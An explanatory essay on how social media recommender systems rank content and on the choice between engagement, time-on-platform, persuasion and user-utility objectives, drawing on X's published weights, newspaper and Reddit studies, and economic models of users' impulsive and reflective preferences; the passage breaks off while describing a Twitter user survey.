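# Engagement, Time on Platform and Persuasion as Recommender Objectives, and the Ethics of Changing What Users Want

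## How a recommender system ranks content

A recommender system is software that selects and orders the items a person sees without that person having asked for a particular one. Recommender systems produce the feeds on Facebook, X and TikTok, the suggestions beside a YouTube video, the rows of films on Netflix and the product lists on Amazon. They give a company more freedom over what to show than a search engine does, because search results are limited by the search term. Developers give a recommender an objective, which is a quantity to maximize. That quantity might represent the content's value to users, the time they spend on the platform, or their movement towards a purchase or vote that someone else has chosen.

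Most social media platforms rank content by predicted engagement, which means recorded behaviour such as clicks, likes, replies, shares and viewing time. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, explains why in *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms*, a 2023 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. A company may care about revenue, loyal users or even civic health, but software can't use these goals to choose which post to show one person at a given moment. It can use engagement, because the platform records within seconds whether the person clicked.

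### From the candidate pool to the top of the feed

X, formerly Twitter, publishes much of the code behind its "For You" feed. The description accompanying its May release (X, 2026) is detailed enough to trace a single post through the system. The post in this example is a short guide to fixing a bicycle puncture, written by a stranger to Daniel, who has just opened the app.

The system first gathers candidates. Some are recent posts from accounts that Daniel follows. The rest, including the puncture guide, come from a search across the whole platform. One neural network turns Daniel's history into a list of numbers, and another does the same for every post. The system multiplies the two lists entry by entry, adds up the products and keeps the posts with the highest totals. De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca (2026), in *Recommender Systems as Control Systems*, call this "two-tower" design the present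 standard and write the basic calculation as s(u,i) = p·q, where p is the user's list and q the item's. If one entry tracked an interest in practical repairs, a high value for both Daniel and the guide would raise the total, but the networks learn the entries from past behaviour and nobody labels them. The search is rough but fast, and on a typical platform it leaves a few hundred posts for the next step, which is slower and more careful.

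Filters then remove duplicates, old posts, posts Daniel has already seen, and anything from accounts he has blocked or containing words he has muted. A larger model uses Daniel's past engagement to estimate the chance of each of fifteen responses to each remaining post, including a like, a reply, a repost, a pause while scrolling, a block and a report. Narayanan describes this kind of prediction as checking how people similar to Daniel responded to posts similar to the guide. He calculates that someone who spends an hour a day on TikTok for four years leaves a record of over half a million videos watched or skipped. Even with this much data, most individual predictions fail. On most platforms, people engage with fewer than one in a hundred of the posts recommended to them, and on TikTok with a little over five in a hundred. The predictions are much better in aggregate, at finding posts that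 many people, or people in a particular niche, will respond to.

The system then combines the predictions into a single number:

Score = Σ (weight of the response × predicted chance of the response)

Σ means "add up over all the responses". Likes, replies and shares have positive weights, while blocks, mutes and reports have negative weights that lower a post's rank. A video service can use the expected minutes watched instead of the probability of a response. On YouTube, a video the user ignores counts as zero minutes, and one the user stops watching after a minute counts as one.

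X's model scores each post independently of the other candidates, so based on these scores alone, ten posts by the same author could fill the screen. A separate rule therefore lowers the scores of an author's additional posts, and another adjusts the scores of posts from accounts the user does not follow. The system then sorts the posts by score, takes the top of the list and runs a last check for deleted posts, spam and violence. If the puncture guide has the highest score, Daniel sees it first.

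### How one weight changes the order

The platform chooses the weights rather than deriving them from Daniel's data. *X algorithm insights highlight key posting strategies* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports the weights that Business Insider found in X's code as of August 2026: 20 points when a user copies a post's link, about 5 for a reply, a quote or a share by direct message, 4 for following the author, 1 for a repost and 0.5 for a like. In 2023, likes and reposts had the same weights, but a reply was worth 13.5, according to Landian News' *Twitter Updates Recommendation Algorithm Weights Under Elon Musk's Leadership*.

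Suppose the puncture guide competes with only one other post, which demands that cyclists pay road tax. The predictions in this table are invented, but the weights are X's. For simplicity, only three types of response count.

| | Puncture guide | Road tax post |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted likes per 1,000 showings | 20 | 4 |
| Predicted reposts per 1,000 showings | 6 | 1 |
| Predicted replies per 1,000 showings | 1 | 3 |
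| Score with a reply at 5 points | 10 + 6 + 5 = **21** | 2 + 1 + 15 = **18** |
| Score with a reply at 13.5 points | 10 + 6 + 13.5 = **29.5** | 2 + 1 + 40.5 = **43.5** |

With the 2026 weight, the guide ranks first. With the 2023 weight, the road tax post ranks first by a wide margin. The order switches when a reply is worth more than 6.5 points. The predictions about Daniel are the same in both rows, but a reply counts as much as ten likes in one and twenty-seven in the other. Someone at the company chooses that weight by judging which kinds of response are worth having, and this is where a platform's values enter the ranking most clearly.

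It also matters which responses the formula counts. In *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?*, written for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan saw no sign that the formula Twitter released in 2023 counted pauses while scrolling. He approved of the omission because people slow down for trashy content that they would never share. X's 2026 list of predicted responses does include these pauses.

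The effects of a weight are hard to predict, as Facebook's experience shows. In 2018 the company introduced a score it called "meaningful social interactions", saying it wanted to show people more from friends and family and less from media and brands. A reshare counted thirty times as much as a like. By 2019 the company had found that viral posts were much more likely to contain misinformation and other harmful material, and in 2020 it cut the reshare weight to 1.5 but kept the weight on comments high. Narayanan suspects that this second formula rewarded posts written to start arguments, but says the leaked documents he used are not enough to establish whether it did.

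Published weights also need careful reading. Companies change them often. In October 2026 X announced that its feed would no longer rely primarily on likes, reposts and replies, as Tom's Guide reported in *Elon Musk just changed X's algorithm*, so the August figures describe the system only as it was then. A post's score also doesn't translate directly into audience size. Twitter's 2023 code multiplied the scores of paying subscribers' posts by two to four, but Narayanan warned against concluding that those posts reached two to four times as many people, because reach depends on how users respond at every further step. Some preferences may not be visible in the code at all, because they are inside a trained model. Wiedemann, in *Code of X's Algorithm Published*, points out that earlier versions of the code openly showed a preference for Elon Musk's posts, whereas the newer version uses a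 trained model to select posts.

### From star ratings to mixed scores

The first recommenders relied on users' ratings. *Beyond Engagement*, Partnership on AI's account of a 2020 workshop on recommender design, describes GroupLens, which was built in the mid-1990s for the discussion forum Usenet and collected ratings that took a single keystroke, and Netflix, which collected star ratings. Few people rated every post or film, so designers turned to users' behaviour, and by the mid-2000s Google News was personalising stories from click histories. Clicks were plentiful, but misleading headlines could easily attract them. YouTube ranked videos by click-through rate until 2012, by which time sexualised thumbnails were widespread. It then switched to expected watch time, which is lower when viewers feel cheated and stop watching. However, watch time suits video better than text, and a person can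 spend an hour on something without being satisfied by it. Platforms now combine many signals in a weighted sum, and some include predicted answers to survey questions. Facebook has asked users whether a post was worth their time, and YouTube has asked how satisfied they were with its recommendations.

### Proxies and A/B tests

Every signal in that history is a proxy, something a company can measure and uses in place of something it can't. A proxy can be quite accurate until someone starts to optimise for it. When headlines are written to describe their articles, people probably click the ones that interest them. Once clicks determine which headlines get an audience, publishers write for clicks, and the link between clicking and being interested weakens. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the general rule that a measure loses its meaning when it becomes a target. Partnership on AI applies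 the law to clickbait, which exists only because what users click differs from what they value.

Ranking by a proxy can do damage even without cynical publishers, because it selects the items with the highest proxy scores, including many whose scores overstate their worth. Narayanan gives the example of an online advertisement showing earwax or toenail fungus. If one viewer in a thousand clicks out of morbid curiosity, the advertising system records a success, because ordinary click rates are tiny, and it does not count the people who left the page in disgust.

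Companies use A/B tests to check changes to their ranking. They show the new ranking to a randomly chosen group of users, keep the old one for a comparison group, and compare the two groups on a measure such as the share of people who open the app on a given day. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average in everything except the ranking, so if they differ by more than chance would produce, the change caused the difference. This is strong evidence, but only about the chosen measure over the period of the test. Facebook found that sending more notifications raised engagement in the short term but lowered it over a year, so a test of a few weeks would have made the change look like an improvement.

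Year-long tests are rare because a platform makes many changes in that time and cannot wait a year to evaluate each one. If a user decides after six months that an app has been fun but of no use to them, the company will find it hard to say which change was responsible. Even a long test misses some effects. The comparison between two groups of users only works if changing the ranking for one group doesn't affect the other. A ranking that coarsened political debate would also affect the comparison group and people who never open the app, so both groups could be worse off without the test showing any difference between them.

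### Revealed, stated and reflective preferences

When a company says its feed gives people what they want, "want" can mean several things. Suppose Daniel goes to bed at eleven and watches short videos until one. His revealed preference, the one an observer would infer from his behaviour, is for two hours of videos. His stated preference, the one he gives when asked the next morning, is to have watched none and slept. His reflective preference is what he would want after thinking it over properly. He might keep the first half hour, as a decent way to unwind after a late shift, and gladly give up the rest.

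Engagement data record only the first kind, and imperfectly. Items near the top of a list get more attention regardless of merit, which De Pasquale and colleagues call position bias, and users can't click on items the system never showed them. Part of what looks like Daniel's taste therefore reflects earlier rankings. Narayanan also worries that swipes and pauses capture quick, automatic reactions better than considered ones. For example, a user may flick past a doctor's reminder about flu shots and linger on an angry video that they later regret watching.

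Stated preferences have faults too. Few people answer surveys, those who do may differ from those who don't, and Daniel's answer in the morning may partly reflect how he would like to see himself. Still, stated preferences and engagement can diverge measurably. Stanford HAI's *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) describes a study that asked 715 X users about their personal values, then scored the posts in two of their feeds against the answers. The "Following" feed came from accounts they had chosen, and the algorithm selected the "For You" feed. The algorithm was more likely to amplify posts into "For You" if they were at odds with a user's stated values than if they were in line with them. The researchers attribute this to people often engaging with what they disagree with. The study doesn't establish what the same users would choose on reflection, since a person may have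 good reason to read things that offend them.

### Personalised and non-personalised ranking

Everything so far concerns personalised content, which a system selects for one person using data about that person. Non-personalised content, such as an editor's front page or a list of the day's most-watched videos, is the same for everyone. A chronological feed, which shows the newest post first, is a mixed case on most social networks. Users see different posts because they follow different accounts, but the rule that orders the posts uses no information about the user.

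Chronological order, sometimes proposed as the neutral alternative to an algorithm, is itself a very simple algorithm that favours whoever posts often and whoever posted last. Instagram reported that by 2016, before it introduced its ranking algorithm, users missed 70% of the posts in their feeds, and what they missed depended largely on when they happened to look. A most-popular list favours whatever is already popular, since a place on the list brings in more viewers.

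Editorial and personalised rankings both influence what people read and watch, because any ordering puts some items where people will see them and others where they won't. An editor who leads a news site with a flood warning directs every visitor to the same story, and anyone can open the page to check. A personalised feed can direct each user to different items, so an outsider needs access to a particular user's feed to see how it influenced them.

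## Choosing what the system is for: user utility, time or persuasion

Whether a platform has chosen good weights for likes, replies and minutes depends on what the ranking is for. Most recommenders serve one of three objectives, or a mixture. User utility is how good the content is for the user, by the user's own considered standard. A time objective is to maximise how long or how often people use the platform. A persuasion objective is to move users towards a belief, attitude or act that someone else has chosen. In *Optimizing the news feed*, the AI researcher Paul Christiano (2016) treats choosing the goal as a separate problem from finding an algorithm that achieves it. The distinction is useful because a company with excellent engineers can still choose a poor goal.

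Each objective can go with a personalised feed or with a common feed for everyone.

| | User utility | Time | Persuasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the goal | The user | The platform | A sponsor, a government or the platform's owner |
| What the operator can measure | Ratings, survey answers, later regret or satisfaction | Minutes, visits, days on which the user opens the app | Purchases, votes, changes in attitude |
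| When the system succeeds | The user, on reflection, is glad of what they saw | The user stays longer or returns more often | More people believe or do what the sponsor wanted |
| Example with common content | A librarian's display of good books | A television schedule built for ratings | An election poster |
| Example with personalised content | A tutor's reading list for one pupil | A video feed ranked by expected watch time | A political advertisement aimed at one type of voter |

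Persuasion differs from user utility in who sets the goal, even when the content is identical. If Daniel installs an app to help him stop smoking, and it shows him films about lung disease, the app serves a goal he chose. If a health ministry pays to show the same films to smokers who never asked for them, its objective is persuasion, although the smokers may well be better off.

User utility is the hardest of the three to measure, because it depends on users' reflective preferences. An engineer who works on Netflix's recommender wrote, in reply to Vendrov and Nixon's essay *Aligning Recommender Systems as Cause Area*, that it was unclear what progress would mean without a measurement. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, warned in the same discussion that people asked for their considered judgments might strike out all their "unvirtuous fun" and then abandon the dull feed that remained.

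Minutes are easy to record, but it is harder to tell what will keep people coming back next year. *Ranking by engagement* (2023) points out that nobody can directly observe how much one post contributed to a user's staying with a platform, and analysts can only infer it from experiments. Platforms therefore rely on predicted engagement, although increasing engagement in the short term can reduce use later, as Facebook found with its notifications.

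A sponsor that wants to persuade people to buy something can count purchases. If it wants to change their opinions, it needs something like an A/B test that compares survey answers. The persuasion and time objectives often operate on the same screen, because a platform that ranks videos to keep people watching can sell ad slots between them to advertisers who want to persuade those viewers.

### Persuasion as an aim and as a side effect

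A feed can change what people think without anyone intending it to. Suppose a platform ranks videos by expected watch time, and the videos people watch longest are hostile to immigration. Some viewers may come to share that hostility. The platform did not choose that attitude, and it would have ranked gardening videos just as highly if people had watched them for as long. By contrast, a lobby group has a persuasion objective if it pays for the same videos to appear and checks polls to see whether they are changing opinions.

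Shah distinguishes deliberate persuasion from the side effects of pursuing engagement. Shah was confident that people could eventually build tools that persuade on purpose, and thought the open questions were whether they would try and what would follow. Shah found the popular arguments that pursuing engagement polarises people as a side effect to be weak, and wanted data.

The cases differ in what the operator would do if its videos stopped changing viewers' attitudes. The video platform would carry on as before, since viewers would still watch for the same amount of time, while the lobby group would try different videos.

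The two cases also require different evidence. To establish a persuasion objective, an investigator looks at contracts, instructions and the figures that staff report as success, and these can show the objective even if the campaign persuaded nobody. To establish a side effect, the investigator has to compare people who used the ranking with people who did not, and may find a large effect that no company document mentions. The remedies also differ, because a platform can end a sponsor's campaign by refusing the money but has to change the ranking to end a side effect. The distinction is less clear when a company learns of a side effect and keeps the ranking because it is profitable. The company still isn't trying to change users' attitudes, but it can no longer call the change an accident.

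### Two users and four items

An invented example shows how far the objectives can diverge. Ana and Ben use an app that will show each of them one item this evening. A company that wants to build an airport runway sponsors two of the four items available. Each entry below gives the item's utility to the person out of ten, the minutes they would spend on it, and how many points it would add to their support for the runway.

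| Item | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| A: a Portuguese lesson | 8, 4, 0 | 1, 2, 0 |
| B: highlights of old football matches | 3, 20, 0 | 7, 15, 0 |
| C: a celebrity's travel diary that praises the runway | 4, 6, 5 | 4, 18, 1 |
| D: a short film about the jobs a runway would bring | 2, 3, 1 | 3, 3, 4 |

Ana is learning Portuguese and gets a lot from a four-minute lesson. She would watch the football for twenty minutes and regret most of that time. Ben has followed football all his life and has no use for Portuguese.

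With a common feed, the app adds the two people's numbers for each item and picks the item with the highest total. With a personalised feed, it picks the best item for each person separately. That makes six possible feeds. Bold type marks the number that each feed maximises.

| Feed | Ana sees | Ben sees | Utility | Minutes | Points for the sponsor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common, chosen for utility | B | B | **10** | 35 | 0 |
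| Common, chosen for time | B | B | 10 | **35** | 0 |
| Common, chosen for persuasion | C | C | 8 | 24 | **6** |
| Personalised for utility | A | B | **15** | 19 | 0 |
| Personalised for time | B | C | 7 | **38** | 1 |
| Personalised for persuasion | C | D | 7 | 9 | **9** |

Personalisation raises the bold number every time. With other figures it might leave the number unchanged, but it could never lower it, because an app that can choose separately for each person is free to give everyone the common winner. If v(u,i) is the value of item i for user u on the chosen objective, then

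Σ over users of (max over items of v(u,i)) ≥ max over items of (Σ over users of v(u,i))

The guarantee covers only the quantity the app maximises. Personalising for time adds three minutes but loses three points of utility, because it moves Ben from football he loves to a travel diary he sits through. Ana and Ben then get 7 points of utility, less than the 10 they get from the common feed chosen for utility. Personalisation improves results on whichever objective the app chooses, so a personalised feed is not necessarily good for its users.

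If the company shows Ana and Ben the same content, it chooses the football whether it is maximising time or utility, and neither of them could tell which. If it personalises the content, total utility is 15 when it maximises utility and 7 when it maximises time. The choice of objective therefore matters more as a system gets better at tailoring content to each person.

The example shows what can happen but not how often. If minutes always rose and fell with utility, the feed personalised for time would also be best for users. Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026), in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, write that what drives engagement often diverges from what users value. The sums also assume that the app knows every score exactly and that a point of utility counts the same for Ana as for Ben.

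### What personalisation did at a newspaper

Aftenposten, Norway's largest printed newspaper, tested a small amount of personalisation on its mobile front page. Holzleitner, Leitner and colleagues (2025) report the test in *Controlled Personalization in Legacy Media Online Services*. It ran for 34 days from 30 November 2023 and covered about 58,000 subscribers. Three of the six researchers work for Schibsted, which owns Aftenposten.

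Editors place the first four articles by hand, along with three or four others further down, and decide which articles are eligible for the remaining positions. A formula then ranks the eligible articles. In the comparison group, an article's score was 50% popularity, 25% recency (adjusted for the news value that journalists assign) and 25% recent click rate on the front page. In the test group, those shares fell to 40%, 20% and 20%, and the other 20% was a prediction of how relevant the article was to the individual reader, based on 21 days of subscribers' clicks.

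An article that scores 80 for popularity, 60 for recency and 70 for click rate would total 72.5 for every reader under the old formula. Under the new one, it gets 58 points from those three parts plus up to 20 for personal relevance, so its total is 78 for a reader with a relevance score of 100 and 60 for a reader with a score of 10. The team kept the personal share low because a larger one might have led readers to miss recent or trending news outside their usual habits.

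The share of displayed articles that readers opened rose from 52.4% to 60.1%, a relative increase of 14.6%. This was mostly because readers scrolled past fewer articles. The average subscriber saw about 12% fewer articles and opened only about 1% more. Active time per opened article rose from 103 to 105 seconds, so total reading time per subscriber went up by roughly 3%. The proportion of clicks that readers abandoned almost at once stayed at 1.5%, which is evidence against the new ranking simply being better at finding clickbait.

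Popular articles also made up a slightly smaller share of what the average reader clicked on (84%, down from 87.6%), and the articles on display were spread more evenly across the paper's sections. However, the Oslo section fell from third to eighth among the sections readers saw most.

Aftenposten kept the new ranking after the test, which was a reasonable decision for a publisher that sells subscriptions and wants people to read widely. It is harder to say whether readers were better served. They scrolled less and read slightly more, which looks like a gain in utility, but the figures measure only behaviour. A higher click rate alone is even weaker evidence. Holzleitner and colleagues describe a 2010 Google News test in which a new method raised clicks on recommended stories by 30%. Total clicks on the site did not rise, because the recommendations had drawn clicks from other parts of the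 page, although people visited 14% more often.

### What it would do on Reddit

Unlike Aftenposten, Reddit's largest politics community has no editors who approve every article beforehand. Its members post news articles from publishers of very uneven quality and argue about them in the comments. Moehring (2023), in *Personalized Rankings and User Engagement*, estimated what would happen if Reddit ranked these posts separately for each user to maximize comments.

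The estimate starts with how a post's position affects the number of comments it receives. Posts near the top are there partly because they attract comments, so simply comparing high and low posts would exaggerate the effect of position. Moehring used a public copy of Reddit's code to recompute the score behind each post's rank. When one post's score slightly exceeds another's, the two swap places although almost nothing about them has changed, so any sudden jump in comments must come from the swap. Moving from second place to first raised the number of new comments by 43.6%.

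Moehring then modeled individual users. In the model, a user who sees a post comments on it if commenting appeals more than doing something else, and the appeal depends on the publisher's political slant and credibility rating. Fitting the model to real comments let Moehring simulate rankings that Reddit had never used.

Under the personalised ranking, users who normally commented on articles from credible publishers continued to do so, while those who normally favoured less credible publishers saw and commented on even more of those publishers' articles. Each group got more of what it had already responded to, and an average over all users would have hidden the difference between them. The publishers each person engaged with also became less politically diverse.

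Moehring also simulated objectives that gave weight to credibility. The most extreme version, which counted only comments on articles from credible publishers, cut total engagement by 5%. A milder version raised those publishers' share of the average user's comments by 6.8 percentage points and cut engagement by 2%. Removing personalisation while still maximising comments reduced engagement by about the same amount, but did not meaningfully improve the quality of what people commented on.

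These are simulations, and they count only comments, so they leave out people who read without commenting. The credibility ratings reflect what advertisers and policymakers want from a platform, which may not be what a given user wants on reflection. A ranking that promotes credible publishers therefore isn't a ranking for user utility. It is closer to a persuasion objective, because someone other than the user has decided what the user ought to read, although it scores the articles rather than any change in the reader's opinions.

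### Two models of an engagement-maximising feed

*Getting the Agent to Wait* (Saeedi, Shen and Shourideh, 2024) studies the same question with an economic model. A reader has to make a decision that depends on a fact, such as whether a used car is reliable. An expert can reveal the fact at any speed and benefits only from the time the reader spends waiting. The reader wants to decide soon, so a wait of length T multiplies the value of a good decision by e^(−δT), where a larger δ means a less patient reader. The expert's best plan is to promise just enough information to keep the reader from leaving.

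When a reader starts out with a different view from the expert's, the expert often does what the paper calls "catering to the bias". If the reader expects the car to be reliable and the expert doubts it, the expert offers to confirm reliability first. The reader values that promise highly, and the expert thinks they will probably never have to keep it, so they can hold the reader's attention while expecting to give up little.

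Suppose two readers have different expectations. With personalised information, the expert can keep each of them uncertain for longer, but neither leaves before learning the truth. With common information, a single stream of news can't keep both as uncertain as the expert would like, and the expert may prefer to let one leave knowing only part of the truth. Readers won't wait as long for news that settles less, so it has to arrive sooner. Common information is therefore faster but less complete than personalised information. In numerical versions of the model, beliefs polarised under both arrangements, and personalisation did not clearly increase the polarisation.

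In *Feed for good?*, Risco and Lleonart-Anguix (2024) model people who communicate and learn on a social media platform, and work out which algorithm an engagement-maximising company would choose to personalise their feeds. They find that this algorithm relies too heavily on similarity between users and locks them into echo chambers, and that learning disappears as the platform grows very large.

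The results probably differ because the two models assume different sources of information. Saeedi and colleagues assume an expert who eventually reveals the truth. In the second model, people learn from one another, so they gain little from a feed full of people who already agree with them. A social network resembles the second model more than the first, but both leave out most of what people do online, and neither supports its main result with data from a real platform. Together they still show that personalising a feed for engagement has no single effect on how much people learn.

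### What a common feed keeps

The totals for Ana and Ben leave out anything that depends on both of them having seen the same item. For example, they can talk about the football the next day if both watched it, or argue over whether a claim about the runway is true if both saw it.

Outsiders can join that argument only if they know what the app showed people, and that knowledge is the most important thing personalisation takes away. Suppose a local resident opposes the runway. When everyone gets the travel diary, the resident can watch it in the app and publish a reply. When the app personalises for persuasion, the resident may get something else and never learn that Ben saw a film about jobs. If the film exaggerates the number of jobs, Ben is unlikely to find out. This can happen even between people who live close to each other. Risco and Lleonart-Anguix mention a woman who could not find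 in her own list the Instagram comments that the app had shown her boyfriend.

Researchers also need to see how a platform produces its ranking. Moehring could recompute Reddit's ranking from public code, but to recompute a personalised ranking, an outsider would also need each user's history and the trained model.

A feed that shows everyone the same content can still serve a bad objective. If a state broadcaster shows every household the same propaganda, critics can see what they need to answer, but they may not be allowed to answer it.

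Giving up personalisation also reduces user utility. In the example, Ana lost five points when the app showed her football instead of Portuguese. The European Union requires certain platforms to offer a feed without profiling, according to a policy briefing by the Knight-Georgetown Institute (KGI, 2025). *Better Feeds* (2025), a longer report by KGI's working group, calls the choice between today's default feeds and non-personalised ones a "false choice", because a platform could personalise for long-term user value instead. The Reddit simulations support that position. However, personalising for user value would not restore outsiders' ability to see what the feed shows. A platform would have to provide that separately, for example by publishing what it showed to whom in a form that protects users' privacy.

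### Whether business pushes platforms towards user utility

If feeds chosen for utility would make people better off, one might expect a company to build them and profit. In 2019 Vendrov and Nixon asked why the big platforms were still optimising for proxies such as clicks and time spent. They saw three possible structural explanations. Better systems might not be worth much money, they might be very hard to build, or the necessary research might be a public good, which every company benefits from but would prefer someone else to pay for.

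Vendrov and Nixon favoured a combination of difficulty and the public-good problem. They compared the situation to that of AlexNet, a neural network that made a breakthrough in image recognition. Google neither invented nor funded it, but invested heavily once it had worked. In their view, businesses do not pay for the early research but will adopt the results as soon as they prove practical and profitable, and they call recommenders that serve users' values "inevitable" in the long run. They put the chance that their whole model was badly wrong at about 30%.

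Shah argued that the essay offered little evidence that recommenders were doing serious harm, and Vendrov later agreed that this evidence was weak and speculative. Shah also asked why well-meaning outsiders should expect to do better than the companies' own staff unless they could point to a specific gap between what is profitable and what is good. The objection is fair, and much of the dispute is about whether such a gap exists.

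Discussing the news-feed essay with readers on the forum LessWrong, Christiano argued that services like Facebook would end up maximising total welfare and then taking their share efficiently, for example through a fee, and that the only question was how long this would take. Suppose that switching from a time objective to a utility objective would be worth £3 a month to each user and would cost the platform £2 per user in lost advertising. If the platform made the switch and charged £2.50, both sides would gain 50p. Somebody has a reason to make a bargain of this kind whenever one is available. Christiano also expected pressure from public opinion and from engineers who care about more than profit.

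A reader replied that economics has many models in which markets fail to maximise welfare, beginning with the textbook monopoly. A monopolist sets its price above cost, so some people go without a product that they value at more than it costs to make. A free social network takes users' attention and shows them advertisements instead of charging money, but the same reasoning applies. If all of Ana's friends are on one network, she will tolerate a lot before leaving, so the company can show her more advertisements than it could if leaving were easy. The reader argued more broadly that markets maximise welfare only under quite specific conditions, so the burden of proof lies with anyone who says that Facebook meets them.

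The £2.50 bargain is fragile even without a monopoly. Ana can't easily check whether the company has changed the objective, so she has little reason to pay for the change. Competition may not help, because rival apps compete for the same evening, and an app that lets people leave satisfied after ten minutes may lose the next fifty minutes to one that keeps them longer. Nobody in the bargain represents people outside the network who have to live with its effects on public debate.

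Christiano forecast a better than even chance that, within five years, a Google or Facebook service would survey users in detail about what they wanted to see and explicitly optimise for the answers. Facebook and YouTube later began using survey answers in their rankings, but as one signal among several. This partly matches the forecast but is far from maximising welfare.

Advertising gives platforms reasons to pursue both engagement and quality. KGI argues that maximising clicks, likes and views this month and this quarter suits the advertising business. But Moehring notes that advertisers dislike appearing beside low-quality news, which gives platforms a commercial reason to promote better material. Holzleitner and colleagues describe a very large test by Iizuka and colleagues on Japan's most popular news app, where low-quality articles often attracted many clicks but fewer people finished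 them. When the app recommended only high-quality articles, the advertisements among them got more clicks and led to more sales. Promoting quality paid in that case, but the reward was for selling things next to good articles, and readers' utility mattered only as far as it helped sales.

A subscription ties a company's income more closely to the user. The Netflix engineer pointed out that Netflix earns money when people subscribe, whether or not they watch, so it should serve them well as long as they spend their money on what they want. Slow Boring's *The case against Meta* similarly contrasts paid subscriptions, which reward what people endorse, with free platforms, which work as temptations. This is the most convincing form of the market argument, because the user pays and can stop paying. But it depends on people reviewing what they pay for, since a company earns as much from a subscriber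 who has forgotten the service as from a delighted one until they cancel.

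## Testing whether time spent reflects what users want

A company that wants to serve its users has to infer what they want mostly from what they did. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) describes a platform that cares only about its users' welfare but can observe only how long they stay. Such a platform can still make people worse off, because people often consume more of something than they would like. The paper compares the platform to a party host who sees that a guest has emptied a bowl of crisps. The host may conclude that the guest loves crisps and refill the bowl, while the guest is hoping that someone will move it out of reach. Refilling the bowl would probably have helped the guest if it had held salad.

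### A user with two selves

The model splits each user into an impulsive self and a reflective self. The impulsive self reacts only to the item on the screen. With probability p, the item appeals to it and the user goes on to the next one without considering whether to leave. Otherwise, the reflective self decides whether to continue. It gets a value v from each item until it loses interest, and nothing from any item after that. It could get W from spending the same time on something else. After each item, it stays interested with probability q.

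Kleinberg and colleagues call p the "moreishness" of the content, borrowing a word for food that makes people want another bite. They count only the reflective self's gains and losses as the user's utility.

The reflective self stays interested for 1/(1 − q) items on average, and each of these brings a net gain of v − W. The impulsive self then keeps the session going for another p/(1 − p) items on average, and each of these costs W, because the user could have been doing something better. Adding up gives

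Expected utility = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

Expected session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

If the expected utility is negative, the reflective self anticipates this and never opens the app, so utility and session length are both zero.

Suppose Daniel gets a value of 2 from each video, his time is worth 1 elsewhere, and q is 0.9, so on average he wants to watch ten videos. The table shows what happens as the videos become more moreish.

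| Moreishness (p) | Average session, in videos | Daniel's utility |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 11 | 9 |
| 0.8 | 14 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 19 | 1 |
| 10/11 | 20 | 0 |

A company that tracked only session length would see steady progress until p passed 10/11, when Daniel would abruptly stop using the app. His sessions are longest at exactly the point where the app is worth nothing to him. This may be why some very heavy users suddenly delete their accounts.

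A platform shouldn't necessarily remove everything moreish, because videos that tempt the impulsive self are often more enjoyable for the reflective self too. Suppose the value of each video is 2 + p instead of a fixed 2. As p increases, Daniel's utility first rises, peaking at about 14.7 when p is 0.68 and sessions average 12 videos. If the company keeps raising p until sessions are as long as they can be, p reaches 0.95, sessions average more than 29 videos, and his utility falls back to zero.

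### Why session lengths can't settle the question

Suppose a new ranking raises Daniel's average session from 10 videos to 14. The company would see the same average whether the cause was moreishness or videos that stay interesting for longer. In the first case, p rises from 0 to 0.8 and his utility falls from 10 to 6. In the second, q rises from 0.9 to about 0.93 while p stays at 0, and his utility rises to 14.

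The full distribution of session lengths may not help either. In the model, p and q affect session length in the same way, so swapping their values leaves the distribution unchanged. Suppose a cookery feed has q = 0.9 and p = 0.8, a gossip feed has q = 0.8 and p = 0.9, each video on either feed is worth 3, and W is 1. Both feeds have the same distribution of session lengths, with an average of 14 videos, but an average visit is worth 16 to the user on the cookery feed and 1 on the gossip feed.

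*Recommended Selves* (2026), a philosophy paper, discusses people who watch one kind of video more than another. They may like that kind best, think it a waste of time and wish for the other, or think both a waste of time and want something else. A system that uses only behavioural data can't tell these people apart. The paper draws on the economist Amartya Sen, who argued in the 1970s that learning someone's preferences requires sources of information other than behaviour, "including introspection and discussion".

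Time spent can also be misleading when users aren't acting on impulse. Suppose Ana wants to fix a dripping tap. One app answers her question in two clips, each worth 6 to her. Another spreads the same advice over ten clips, each worth 1.5. If W is 1 and p is 0, her utility is 2 × (6 − 1) = 10 on the first app and 10 × (1.5 − 1) = 5 on the second. She spends five times as long on the second app but gets half the utility. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that whenever the feed with the longest sessions is worse for the user than the best available feed, it is either more moreish or, as in Ana's case, holds the user's interest for longer with less valuable items.

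They also show that maximising time does little harm when nothing on the platform is very moreish and all of it is about equally valuable. For example, if p never exceeds 0.1, every item's value is within 0.05 of 2, and sessions on the best feed average ten items, then maximising session length lowers the user's utility by at most about 1.2 points. A recipe site might come close to meeting these conditions, but a large video platform probably doesn't, because its content ranges from lectures to celebrity gossip.

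Users could in principle correct the ranking themselves by refusing what they don't want. Shirali (2025), in *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, gives the example of a person who wants calm music while working but is also a fan of a singer whose songs distract her. She listens to twenty songs each time she accepts a recommendation of the singer, and ten each time she accepts calm music. If she always accepts calm music, she has to refuse the singer more than half the time before an algorithm that maximises listening would favour calm music. Each time she refuses, she misses music she would have enjoyed. Shirali finds that this is only worthwhile for people who plan far enough ahead, and that everyone else ends up adapting to the algorithm. A button that let users signal disinterest with one extra click would make the task much easier.

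The two-selves model is theoretical, so it doesn't show how large p is on any real platform. It also assumes that users correctly predict how much they will get from a visit, and that using an app today doesn't change how much they want it tomorrow. Experiments can measure the size of the problem and test these assumptions.

### Asking Twitter users about their tweets

The most direct test is to ask people whether they want what an engagement ranking shows them. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, did this with 806 American Twitter users in February 2023. A browser extension collected and hid the first ten tweets Twitter's algorithm would have shown each person. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. They then showed people both sets in random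 order and asked about each tweet, including whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

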